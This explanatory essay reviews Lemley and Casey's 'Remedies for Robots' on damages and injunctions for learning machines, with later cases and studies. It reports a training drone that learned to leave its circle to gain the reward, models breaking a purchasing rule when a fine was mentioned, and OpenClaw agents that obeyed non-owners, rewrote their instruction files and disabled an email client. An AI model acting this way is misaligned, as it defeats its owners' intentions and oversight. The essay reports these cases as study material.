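# Remedies for Robots: How Injunctions and Damages Can Govern Learning Machines

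## How court remedies work, and why learning machines strain them

A remedy is what a court gives or orders once it has found, or foresees, a legal wrong, such as money for the victim or an order to the wrongdoer to stop. The law of remedies developed around people and companies, who own property, can read an order and mostly want to avoid punishment. In *Remedies for Robots*, published in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Lemley and Casey (2019) ask how much of that law still works when the harm comes from a machine that has learned its own behaviour. Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has litigated for decades. Bryan Casey was a lecturer there and a fellow at Stanford's centre for automotive research when they wrote the article.

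"Remedies for Robots" begins with a self-flying drone, an example from a 2014 conference talk. Engineers were training the drone to stay inside a circle and head for the middle, and they gave it positive feedback for successful flights. For a while it grew quicker and more accurate. Then it started to turn away from the centre whenever it came near the edge, and to fly out of the circle altogether. The engineers took a long time to see why. Whenever the drone had strayed during tests, they had switched it off and somebody had carried it back inside. The training had therefore tied leaving the circle to a sudden return. When the drone was far from the middle, leaving was the best way back, so it flew out because its training rewarded that, not because of a malfunction.

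Most legal writing about harm from such a drone concerns liability, meaning who, if anyone, broke a legal duty. Lemley and Casey set liability aside and address the next question, which they put as "What do I get when I win?" This question arises across many fields of law. They define a robot broadly, as any hardware or software that behaves intelligently. With some hesitation, they include simple statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

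### What a court can give

Most remedies are based on the idea of the rightful position, the position a party would have been in had the wrong not happened. Lemley and Casey take the phrase from Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of remedies, and it is still standard in the field. Laycock is one of the two lead drafters of the remedies volume in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), which sets out American law on civil wrongs (torts), chiefly for judges. The volume, which the Institute's members approved in May 2026, begins its chapter on compensatory damages with a section headed ["Restoring the Rightful Position"](#).

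A hypothetical case shows how remedies differ. A company copies a rival's trade secret. The rival loses $1 million in sales, and the copier earns $3 million. Compensatory damages of $1 million put the rival in its rightful position. Disgorgement takes the copier's whole $3 million profit, which puts the copier in *its* rightful position, even though the rival ends up with more than it lost. Punitive damages add a sum to punish or deter. An injunction orders the copier to stop using the secret, and the court can penalize it for contempt if it disobeys. Injunctions can also require action. American courts have used them to order changes in how prisons and schools operate. The American Law Institute covers each of these remedies in its own sections.

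Compensatory damages serve mainly to make up the victim's loss, so they apply to machines fairly easily. Somebody built the robot and somebody owns it, though deciding which of them should pay is harder. The other remedies work largely by changing what the wrongdoer does next, which Lemley and Casey see as a problem when the wrongdoer is a machine. People fear jail, dislike losing what they have gained and feel shame, but a sanction affects a machine's choices only if its design or training gives the sanction some weight.

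### How a machine comes to do harm

For much of the history of artificial intelligence, programmers wrote a machine's rules by hand, such as "if something is a dog, it has four legs." Such rules are predictable and easy to explain, but a program that follows them cannot handle a three-legged dog unless its programmers anticipated one. The method suits a warehouse, where programmers can list most of what a robot will meet, but not a busy street. With machine learning, engineers instead specify a goal and supply examples, and the program adjusts itself through trial and feedback to better meet the goal. The engineers no longer need to foresee every case, but they give up some control over what the machine learns, and often some understanding of it.

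Lemley and Casey sort the resulting harms into six kinds:

- Unavoidable harms come with the activity itself, as when someone steps in front of a self-driving car too late for any braking to help.
- Deliberate least-cost harms follow from trade-offs, such as how much room a car leaves for cyclists on one side and for other cars on the other.
- Defect-driven harms follow from a bug, a hardware failure or too little precaution.
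- Misuse harms start with other people. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks, and the company withdrew it after sixteen hours.
- Unforeseen harms surprise the designers, as the drone did.
- Systemic harms fall on whole groups, as when insurance formulas charge careful drivers with poor credit more than bad drivers with good credit.

A learning system can cause unforeseen harm even when its data is accurate. In the 1990s, researchers trained a system on data from pneumonia patients at 78 hospitals, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that relied on the system to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients most at risk. The researchers caught the error because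 their model was simple enough to inspect, which larger models often are not.

Of the six kinds, only the defect-driven one centers on a mistake in design or manufacture. This matters for remedies because much of the law on punishment and deterrence is based on the assumption that a wrongdoer could have behaved better.

### A prohibition or a price

How a remedy should apply to a machine depends on how one understands legal rules, and Lemley and Casey illustrate two views with a red traffic light. On what they call the normative view, drivers are forbidden to run the light. The state would stop every violation if it could, but it cannot police every junction, so it fines the drivers it catches. On the economic view, the law only attaches a consequence to running the light, and drivers who are willing to risk the fine may do so.

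Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, gave a famous statement of the economic view in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised anyone who wants to know the law "and nothing else" to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what the courts will do to him, not about right and wrong, so he sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes denied that this was cynicism and offered it as a way to study law without confusing it with morals. But he thought one could sensibly speak of a duty, and not only of a price, where a court grants an injunction and will jail a defendant who disobeys.

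People do not generally behave like the bad man, as Lemley and Casey acknowledge. They cite *French v Dwiggins*, a 1984 Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident, which arose as the state was expanding what bereaved families could recover. The court reasoned that the defendant could not be expected to have acted differently under the new law. That is one court's reasoning rather than evidence of how drivers behave, but it is hard to imagine a driver changing his speed because of a new statute on damages. Companies come closer to the bad man, since nobody can jail a corporation.

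A programmer, unlike a driver, has to pick one of the two views. Lemley and Casey argue that a programmer can write a prohibition as an IF-THEN rule (if the light is red, then do not enter the junction) or as an infinite penalty for entering. The economic view becomes a finite penalty, or weight, which the machine compares with the expected gain. They liken the IF-THEN rule to an injunction, Holmes's exception, written in code, and the weight to a liability rule, which lets a person do the harmful thing and pay for it.

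A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let *b* be the value of the time saved by crossing on red, *p* the chance of a ticket, *F* the fine, *q* the added chance of a crash and *D* the damage a crash would do. A machine built on the economic view crosses whenever

*b* > *pF* + *qD*.

Suppose crossing carries a 2 per cent chance of a $200 ticket, an expected cost of $4, and adds a one in 100,000 chance of a $500,000 crash, an expected cost of $5. The machine crosses only when the time saved is worth more than $9. Under an IF-THEN rule, the machine does not consider the value of the time saved. An infinite penalty on crossing gives the same result, because no saving of time can outweigh it.

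### Why Lemley and Casey expect prices

People rarely mean an absolute rule to be absolute. Human drivers understand that "don't run a red light" allows exceptions when there is a good reason and the road is clear. For example, crossing may be sensible if a truck is about to hit the car from behind. A programmer can write in that exception, but has to think of it first, and then of all the others. Infinite penalties add another problem. If crossing on red and letting the passenger die both carry one, the car can't choose between them by comparing penalties. Attaching an infinite penalty to a mere risk is worse, because even a one-in-a-million chance of harm would then count as infinitely bad, and the car would never drive at all.

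Learning makes this harder, because engineers cannot reliably predict how a fixed prohibition will interact with behaviour the machine has learned. So Lemley and Casey expect designers to use outright bans rarely and to have most robots weigh actions against goals and risks. Remedies would then influence machines through cost internalization, which means making whoever causes a harm bear its cost so that they take it into account. A machine of this sort obeys the law when obeying costs less than breaking it, and Lemley and Casey conclude that such robots will be the first physical examples of Holmes's "bad man".

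The forecast is persuasive for systems with an explicit objective, such as route planners or trading programs, but it fits language models less well. A company can now give a model a rule in ordinary English, with no IF-THEN statement and no number attached, which is neither of the two forms that Lemley and Casey described in 2019. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested such a rule in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They set up twelve models as purchasing assistants, told each to be cost-conscious, and asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

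When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in every trial, whereas a bad man would have bought the cheap toner every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent. Another version described certification as optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Certified toner now had the lower expected cost, yet Gemini chose it in only 18 per cent of trials. Its behaviour fits neither the good citizen nor the bad man. Mentioning a small penalty seems to have led Gemini to treat the command as a price, and it then responded poorly to that price.

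This test covered one simulated purchase, and a model reading about a fine in a prompt is very different from a company paying one. Still, the variation between models is evidence against assuming that every machine naturally behaves like the bad man. Okamoto and colleagues also found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of how they trained the models predicted which ones would follow the rule.

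Some legal scholars would like to design AI systems that don't reason like Holmes's "bad man", who cares about law only for its sanctions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, raises the possibility of systems that take what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view", which would mean treating law as a standard for their conduct and not merely as a source of sanctions to avoid. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) draws the same contrast between Holmes and Hart. The models that obeyed without the prospect of a fine behaved somewhat like the systems proposed, although obedience in a toner purchase is weak evidence that they had adopted a settled standard.

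### Who chooses the number

Where designers use weights, the problem of unlisted exceptions eases because a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty, but the penalty itself is hard to set. Lemley and Casey describe what setting it would take. Someone has to foresee what could go wrong and decide which of those things to ban, discourage or allow. Someone also has to estimate how likely each harm is in a given situation and assign it a penalty, even if the harm is as vague as a loss of privacy or as contentious as a death. The penalty has to be in units that the machine uses. A parole program might minimise reoffending and a self-driving car might minimise travel time, so a designer would have to convert a fine in dollars into those units.

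Mistakes in a weight are also harder to notice than mistakes in a rule. Anyone can see that a car has failed if it sits at a red light while a truck speeds toward it. But suppose the true cost of a crash in the earlier example were $1 million, not $500,000. The car should then cross only when the time saved is worth more than $14. Using the wrong figure, it would cross when the time was worth just over $9. Every car running the same code would do this at every junction, and most of the crossings would end without incident. Tort law has largely avoided setting such figures in advance, and usually leaves juries to choose them after an injury, one case at a time.

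## Damages: who pays, how harm is priced, and what a price can deter

### Who pays

Someone has to pay damages before they can influence a machine, and machines rarely have money. Lemley and Casey mention one exception, a shopping program with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin, which bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport before Swiss police seized it. Otherwise a person or a company pays, which may mean the designer, whoever collected the training data, the owner, or the user. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, one company arguably filled all of these roles, but the backup driver, who did not brake, was another candidate.

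Suppose a self-flying passenger drone crashes. If the design was defective, the designer may have to pay. If another company caused the crash by modifying the software after the sale, the law commonly shifts responsibility away from the manufacturer. If some of the code is open source, it is unclear who is responsible for it. Suppliers have long blamed one another for faulty products, and Lemley and Casey expect courts to resolve these disputes as they have earlier ones. The important difference they see is that a machine that keeps learning after it is sold acts partly on its original design and partly on what it has encountered since, and there may be no way to tell which of the two caused the harm.

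AI agents, which are language models with the means to run software and send messages, can make it hard to decide who should pay for harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The model's supplier had shaped each agent through training, and the owner had shaped it through instruction files and permissions. The agent could rewrite those files during a conversation, and some agents complied with people who were not their owners. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its whole email client in a dispute over keeping something confidential. If the owner had lost a customer as a result, the owner could have blamed the model's supplier, the developers of OpenClaw or the person who made the request, and each of them could have blamed the owner.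 The paper leaves open who is responsible. Because the researchers set out to provoke failures, their cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, is usually known by its bill number, AB 316, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking at full price. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia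 tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

AB 316 does little to settle how damages are divided among the remaining defendants. Two business groups that opposed it feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025), notes amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. Under the final text, defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The makers of the drone that learned to leave its circle could not plead that it acted on its own, but they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. When harm arises from learning, that argument may give defendants much of the protection that the barred defence would have given them.

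How damages are divided affects deterrence as well as fairness. A company takes a cost into account only if it expects to pay it, so if a designer and an owner each expect the other to pay, neither has a reason to make the machine safer. Even a company that expects to pay may not design its machines to take damages into account. Lemley and Casey point out that programmers are not economists, may resent interference from the legal department, and may have different targets from the sales staff. The fear of losing customers can also outweigh the threat of damages. A carmaker that announced its car would sacrifice the driver to save a pedestrian might lose more in sales than it would have paid in damages.

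### From fault to cost

Lemley and Casey would make the law less concerned with blame. In an ordinary accident case, the victim usually has to show that the defendant acted unreasonably. Judge Learned Hand turned this test into algebra in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution was careless if

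*B* < *PL*.

Suppose an extra sensor on a driverless car would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance, over the car's life, of killing a pedestrian, and that the loss from the death would be $9 million. The expected loss, *PL*, is then $90. A company that leaves out the sensor is careless if the sensor costs $60 but not if it costs $300, in which case the pedestrian's family gets nothing.

Under strict liability, the company would pay the $9 million in both cases. It would still fit the $60 sensor and leave out the $300 one, because a sensor saves it only $90 in expected damages. Strict liability therefore changes who bears the remaining loss, but not necessarily how much care the company takes. It also leaves the company, rather than a jury, to work out which precautions are worth their cost.

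For machines, Lemley and Casey lean towards this second approach. They want the law to move away from moral culpability and towards cost internalization, because blame does not make a program more careful, a lawyer cannot cross-examine a car about its state of mind, and a regulator can sometimes directly ban a design that should not be on the road. A compensation scheme or social insurance might handle some claims instead of the courts.

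Lemley and Casey would not make manufacturers of driverless cars pay for every collision. In most of the accidents they knew of between driverless and human-driven cars, a person had run into the driverless car, often because it had done something lawful but unexpected, such as stopping completely at an intersection. If manufacturers paid for those crashes too, driverless cars would cost more than they should, and people would keep driving themselves for longer. Manufacturers would also have less reason to invest in safety, since the investment could not protect them from other people's mistakes. When a human is involved, Lemley and Casey therefore keep comparative fault, which divides a loss according to each side's share of responsibility. They want courts to compare fault in the spirit of Hand's formula, by weighing costs and risks and ignoring states of mind.

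Lemley and Casey also want machines to keep improving, which ordinary negligence law does not necessarily encourage. It compares a driver with other people, who change slowly and sometimes for the worse. If enough people text at the wheel, juries might come to treat texting as they now treat using the car radio. They suggest comparing a machine with others of its type, a test they call "robotic reasonableness". The law could protect a car from liability if the car was significantly safer than average, or hold it liable if it lagged behind similar cars.

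Shielding the safest cars from liability would leave pedestrians hit by those cars without compensation, and Lemley and Casey themselves doubt that injured people should go without any remedy. Penalizing manufacturers that lag behind their peers avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on who those peers are. If every manufacturer leaves out the $60 sensor, none would be penalized for lagging, even though all of them fail Hand's test.

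### The price of a life

The $9 million in the example is at the top of the range that American federal agencies generally used when Lemley and Casey wrote. They quote a 2016 legal ethics textbook that put the agencies' figures at roughly $6 million to $9 million and estimates worldwide at $70,000 to $16.3 million. The sensor would be worth 70 cents at the bottom of the worldwide range and $163 at the top. American courts typically awarded a fraction of the agencies' figures for a wrongful death.

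This inconsistency matters less for human drivers, most of whom avoid hitting people without calculating what it would cost them. A company that programs a car may have to put a dollar figure on that harm in writing, and the victim's lawyers may later find it. Jurors tend to react badly to such calculations. Lemley and Casey cite the Ford Pinto controversy, in which internal memos that seemed to weigh lives against business considerations horrified jurors.

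Now suppose the company expects a jury to award $50 million if it finds the $9 million figure in the company's code. The expected cost of the risk rises from $90 per car to $500, so the company fits the $300 sensor. Over 100,000 cars, it spends $30 million to prevent one death, which we assumed to be a $9 million loss. Many people would think the money well spent, but if they are right, $9 million was too low, and the company should openly use a higher value for every risk. A punitive award instead makes the company act on a number that nobody has defended as the value of a life.

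The dollar value a company assigns to a life may also change over time. If the company raises the figure in its code from $9 million to $50 million, the next jury may still punish it for putting a price on a life. Lemley and Casey call this problem recursive, and they would stop juries from deciding remedies in some cases, or closely constrain what they can award.

This argument works only if compensation is accurate. If courts award $3 million for a death that is a $9 million loss, the company will spend no more than $30 on a precaution worth $90. A punitive award may, by accident, bring the total closer to the right figure. Lemley and Casey accept that courts often undercompensate, partly because legislatures have capped damages, and they propose fixing the compensation. That would be a better solution, but it requires changing a large body of law, and abolishing punitive damages first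 would leave damages for some harms too low in the meantime.

Accurately priced damages also deter too little when a company cannot pay them. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets creates a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 million. A bigger award would not raise that loss. Lemley and Casey expect more defendants who cannot pay as AI systems become easier to design. They suggest looking past the owner or user to the manufacturer, but that helps only if the manufacturer could pay for the disaster.

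### Harm that nobody traces

Damages also deter less if the wrongdoer often escapes paying them. Economists' standard answer is to set the penalty at *H*/*d*, where *H* is the harm and *d* is the probability of detection, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. If courts trace a $9 million harm to its source one time in three, the penalty would be $27 million.

Lemley and Casey think this multiplier may suit machines better than people. A guaranteed year in prison and a one in ten chance of ten years might deter people equally well, but the second seems unfair to the few who serve ten years. A machine can respond to the odds, and few people would mind if it were unlucky. Finding *d* is the hard part. A car crash usually leaves a record and often a video, but a parole program that treats black applicants worse than similar white ones leaves only a statistical pattern, which its owner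 may not want anyone to look for. Corporate cover-ups have often collapsed because so many people knew about them, and Lemley and Casey suggest that fewer people may have to know a robotics firm's secrets.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how often anyone pays. It used GPT-4 Turbo to classify what followed 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. Those responsible for the harm made some kind of statement in 541 incidents, or 51 per cent. Only 15 per cent led to any form of remedy, and 6 per cent, about 64 incidents, involved a mention of compensation.

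The 6 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the chance of detection, so it doesn't justify multiplying every award by seventeen. The repository includes controversies in which nobody may have broken the law. It omits harm that nobody noticed, and private settlements often stay out of the news. The model classified actions correctly 87 per cent of the time on a sample that people had also coded, so its count for such a small category could be far off. Still, public controversies over AI systems seem usually to end without a reported payment. A company that estimated its exposure from what it had seen happen to others would probably expect to pay little for the harm it caused.

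### Punishment

People also punish for reasons unrelated to deterrence. In *Revenge against Robots* (2018), the law professor Christina Mulligan argues that if punishing robots gives injured people the right kind of psychological benefit, "we should punish robots." Lemley and Casey half-jokingly call this a right to punch a robot, but they take the idea seriously. They think much of remedies law exists to make people feel better. They accept that punishing a robot may help a victim but find it wasteful, rather like kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it is being hurt. They also doubt that people will stop doing it.

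Mulligan's argument depends on whether victims feel better, which is a question for psychologists. Even if they do, the owner of a punched robot loses at most that robot. But a large punitive award may lead a manufacturer to change the code in every machine it sells, so the victim's relief would have to justify the effects on everyone who uses or meets those machines.

*Benavides v Tesla* is the largest recent test of punitive damages in this area. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers blamed both the driver and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible (Insurance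 Journal, 2026). The jury put compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $43 million (Michigan Public, 2025), and added $200 million in punitive damages, which made up about 82 per cent of Tesla's bill.

The split between Tesla and McGee is the kind of comparative fault that Lemley and Casey want to keep. The punitive award fits their scheme less well, because it raised Tesla's total to almost twice the whole loss. Under the detection formula, that total would be right if manufacturers ended up paying for only about 53 per cent of comparable harm, but the jury was not applying that formula. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, traces the punitive claim to Tesla's public statements and marketing. This makes the case a poor test of the prediction that juries will punish a machine for putting a price on lives. It also weakens the objection to punishment here, since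 the people who decide how to advertise a car can be deterred in the ordinary way.

The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supporting Tesla objected in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the plaintiffs had faulted the car for lacking three features that were not customary in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They warned that such braking can also respond to phantom threats and cause a rear-end collision. They argued that manufacturers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more.

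These groups include insurers and trade associations with an interest in smaller awards, but the incentive they describe is a real possibility. A robotic reasonableness standard would instead compare the safety records of 2019 cars with similar driver assistance, and a car with every customary feature might still do badly.

The amount Tesla will pay is still uncertain. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, as Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million. Tesla has also said that a pre-trial agreement limits what it will pay. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026). Seven years after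 the crash, an engineer who wanted to put the cost of such a crash into a car's code would not yet know what number to use.

### Taking the profit

Disgorgement of profits avoids some of this guesswork because it starts from what the wrongdoer gained. It suits conduct that the law wants to stop altogether. The company in the earlier example would have no reason to copy its rival's trade secret if it had to hand over the whole $3 million it made. The remedy makes little sense for a car crash, because a driverless car gains nothing by hitting a pedestrian, and taking everything its owner earned from driving would penalize a useful activity.

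Lemley and Casey see a practical advantage in disgorgement. A court that takes away a profit can wait until trial to measure it, while deterring harm through damages requires somebody to predict who will be hurt and how badly. Measuring the profit can be difficult with a trade secret, whose benefit may be as vague as reaching the market sooner, but it is still likely to be easier than forecasting injuries.

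"Remedies for Robots" also argues that disgorgement has two weaknesses. A profit-maximizing program would treat the loss of all its gains like any other cost, without the sting that people feel. Disgorgement would therefore fully deter it only if courts caught every violation. If the copier has an even chance of getting away with it, it would keep $1.5 million on average, so copying is still profitable.

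Later in the article, Lemley and Casey recommend minimizing the "psychologically-driven" parts of deterrence, among which they list disgorgement and jail. They do not explain how this fits with the advantage they found in disgorgement earlier. The best reading is probably that they object to relying on the pain of losing everything. Measuring a gain after the fact doesn't depend on psychology, and it works as well against a company that runs a trading program as against a person. On that reading, courts should reserve disgorgement for conduct that the law wants to stop, and adjust it for the chance of detection. With an even chance of being caught, the copier would have to pay $6 million for copying to stop being worthwhile. That is more than either its own $3 million profit or its rival's $1 million loss, so a court could reach the figure only by adding punitive damages.

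## Injunctions: ordering a learning machine to change its behaviour

With an injunction, a court can tell the defendant what to do instead of having to work out the right sum to award. Lemley and Casey see an obvious attraction in using injunctions on machines. People and companies sometimes defy court orders, but a machine will follow an order once somebody has translated it into code. If a court ordered a self-driving car to keep to the speed limit, it could expect the car to do so every time.

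That reliability helps only if the order is good, the defendant can carry it out, and obeying it does not create a worse problem. Lemley and Casey doubt that courts can count on any of these conditions.

### Three ways for an order to fail

Court orders to people have unwritten exceptions. If a court forbids a landowner to cut timber and a rotten tree is about to fall on a neighbour's house, the court will not punish him for felling it. For a machine, as with the red light, somebody has to spell the exceptions out. If a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a child, its programmer still has to decide whether it may do so for adults, dogs, deer and squirrels. Swerving into the oncoming lane might be right to avoid a child but wrong to avoid a squirrel, unless the road is clear. The natural way to make these decisions is to weight each outcome, which brings back the pricing problem that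 the injunction was supposed to avoid.

A judge must also consider how the machine might reach the result. The engineers who trained the drone did not foresee its shortcut, and a judge would know far less about the machine than they did. Even a well-written order can go wrong when a programmer with no legal training turns it into code.

The second difficulty is that courts give orders to people, and the defendant may not control the machine. A police force that uses a discriminatory program may have neither the skill nor the legal right to alter it. A court might only be able to order the force to ask the supplier for a change, or to stop using the program until it gets one.

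Suing the developer does not necessarily solve this. Suppose a court orders the maker of a parole program to stop it from considering race. The maker can delete race from the data, but the program may learn to use the street where a prisoner grew up, which in a segregated city largely reveals race. Lemley and Casey see a program that uses family poverty as different, because poverty itself explains the difference in reoffending. To enforce the order, somebody would have to tell these cases apart inside a model that nobody fully understands. Retraining on different data may help, but its results are hard to predict. Lemley and Casey expect judges to have little patience with lawyers who say their client can't comply.

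Obeying an injunction can also cause harm. Men, for example, reoffend more often than women. Suppose that, among defendants with otherwise identical records, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women would reoffend, and that four in five defendants are men. A program that ignores gender would give everyone the average risk, 36 per cent. If judges detained anyone above 30 per cent, they would detain all the women, whose true risk is 20 per cent. Lemley and Casey cite a 2018 evaluation of a pretrial risk tool in Kentucky as a real example of this problem. They accept that a court might still order the program to ignore gender, because the Constitution may require it, but the court should know that the order could harm women.

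The effect of an injunction also depends on what replaces the machine. If a court halts a flawed policing program, officers will make the decisions again, and some of them may be more biased than the program was.

### Too vague or too precise

American federal courts can't simply order a defendant to obey the law. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the acts it covers in reasonable detail. A defendant who may face penalties for contempt needs to know what to do. In *Mitchell v Seaboard System Railroad* (1989), an appeals court threw out an order that merely forbade violations of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Another appeals court did the same in 1996 with an order not to discharge waste in violation of the Clean Water Act.

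A judge therefore can't just order a carmaker not to run over children. A specific order, in Lemley and Casey's example, would require the car to stop if the likelihood of a pedestrian imminently entering the intersection exceeds 0.2 per cent.

That order is clear, but it may be a bad one. Suppose that, when a pedestrian steps out and the car does not stop, one such encounter in a hundred is fatal. Using the earlier figure of $9 million for a death, the expected loss at the threshold is

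0.002 × 0.01 × $9 million = $180.

A few seconds' delay costs far less than $180, so a car that weighed costs would stop at a much lower likelihood than the one the judge set. At walking pace, with almost no chance of a fatal collision, the judge's number might make the car stop too often. The likelihood also comes from the car's own software. If the software underestimates how often people step out, the car can comply perfectly and still hit them. To prevent that, the judge would have to regulate how the car makes its estimates, which would mean helping to design it.

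Courts usually avoid ordering a change in behaviour. They are more willing to forbid a change, and they have been reluctant to redesign products. In 2007, for instance, a federal court refused to order Google and Microsoft to display certain search results prominently. With a learning machine, even an order not to do something requires a redesign, so Lemley and Casey think courts should be careful with both kinds of order.

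"Remedies for Robots" proposes a compromise in which the court orders a result and lets the company work out how to achieve it. It also recommends giving the company time, because rushed code is often bad and nobody should put an untested fix on the road. The court still has to define the result precisely enough to satisfy Rule 65(d).

American courts have some experience supervising change in systems they don't fully understand. When judges tried to reform prisons and school districts, general orders often failed, so they issued increasingly detailed ones and appointed special masters to oversee the institutions. Lemley and Casey can imagine a judge adjusting an algorithm in the same way, but they hesitate to recommend the prison and school injunctions as a model because these are among the most controversial that courts issue.

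Software gives courts one advantage, because a company such as Tesla can update cars it has already sold, whereas an injunction against an ordinary product generally affects only future sales. Courts in patent and copyright cases have sometimes ordered companies to send out updates that remove an infringing feature from devices in customers' homes. Those customers took no part in the case, and Lemley and Casey note that they may object when their property suddenly works differently. A mistaken order is also more dangerous if it could change all of a company's cars on the road at once. This strengthens the case for allowing time to test.

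### A measured result: Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta's software relied partly on traits such as race and sex to predict who would respond to an ad. As a result, the people who saw the ad could differ markedly from the people the advertiser had tried to reach. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled, and six days later a federal court in New York entered the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) as a judgment.

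Some of its terms concerned design, such as a requirement that Meta stop letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. The main term concerned a result. Meta had to build a system that would bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The eligible audience was the users who matched the advertiser's criteria and had seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days.

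Nobody yet knew how close Meta could get, so the agreement set aside the rest of 2022 for development, with monthly meetings between Meta and the government. It would have lapsed if they had failed to agree on targets. The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023 and gave Meta until the end of that year to meet the main ones. Meta had a defined result to reach, a free choice of method and about eighteen months, which was very close to what Lemley and Casey had proposed.

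The targets use a measure called variance. Let *e* be a group's share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience, and *d* its share of the displays of one particular ad. The variance is

½ Σ |*e* − *d*|,

added up over the groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's ad displays, but 40 per cent of an ad's displays go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. One display in ten would have to move from women to men to make the two match.

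An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the government's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 displays between May and August 2024:

| Variance limit | Share of ads required to meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
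| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta's margin was smaller at first. Guidehouse reported that in the last four months of 2023, 81.3 per cent of ads with at least 300 displays met the 10 per cent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 per cent.

Compliance was therefore measurable, though mostly with Meta's own data. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same percentages, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Meta estimated race from surnames and postal areas. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before it counted. The terms made enforcement slow. The government could not start the dispute procedure until Meta had missed its targets for two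 periods in a row, and then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. In all 18 pairs they used to study race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the correction and below 10 per cent with it. They could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the corrected ads. This may make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were, but the variance fell in every pair.

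Across all 36 pairs, corrected ads also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, *both* groups saw less of it. This is the third failure that Lemley and Casey described. The figures come from ads with $20 budgets, and the two ads in each pair went to separate audiences, so the effect on a large housing campaign could be quite different.

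Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. Variance is based on how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small and huge ads equal weight. Using the sizes of political ads as a guide, they calculated that Meta could meet the 81 per cent target while leaving out the largest ads, which accounted for 79 per cent of all displays. They did not show that Meta did this, but a company that trains software to meet a flawed measure risks repeating the drone engineers' mistake.

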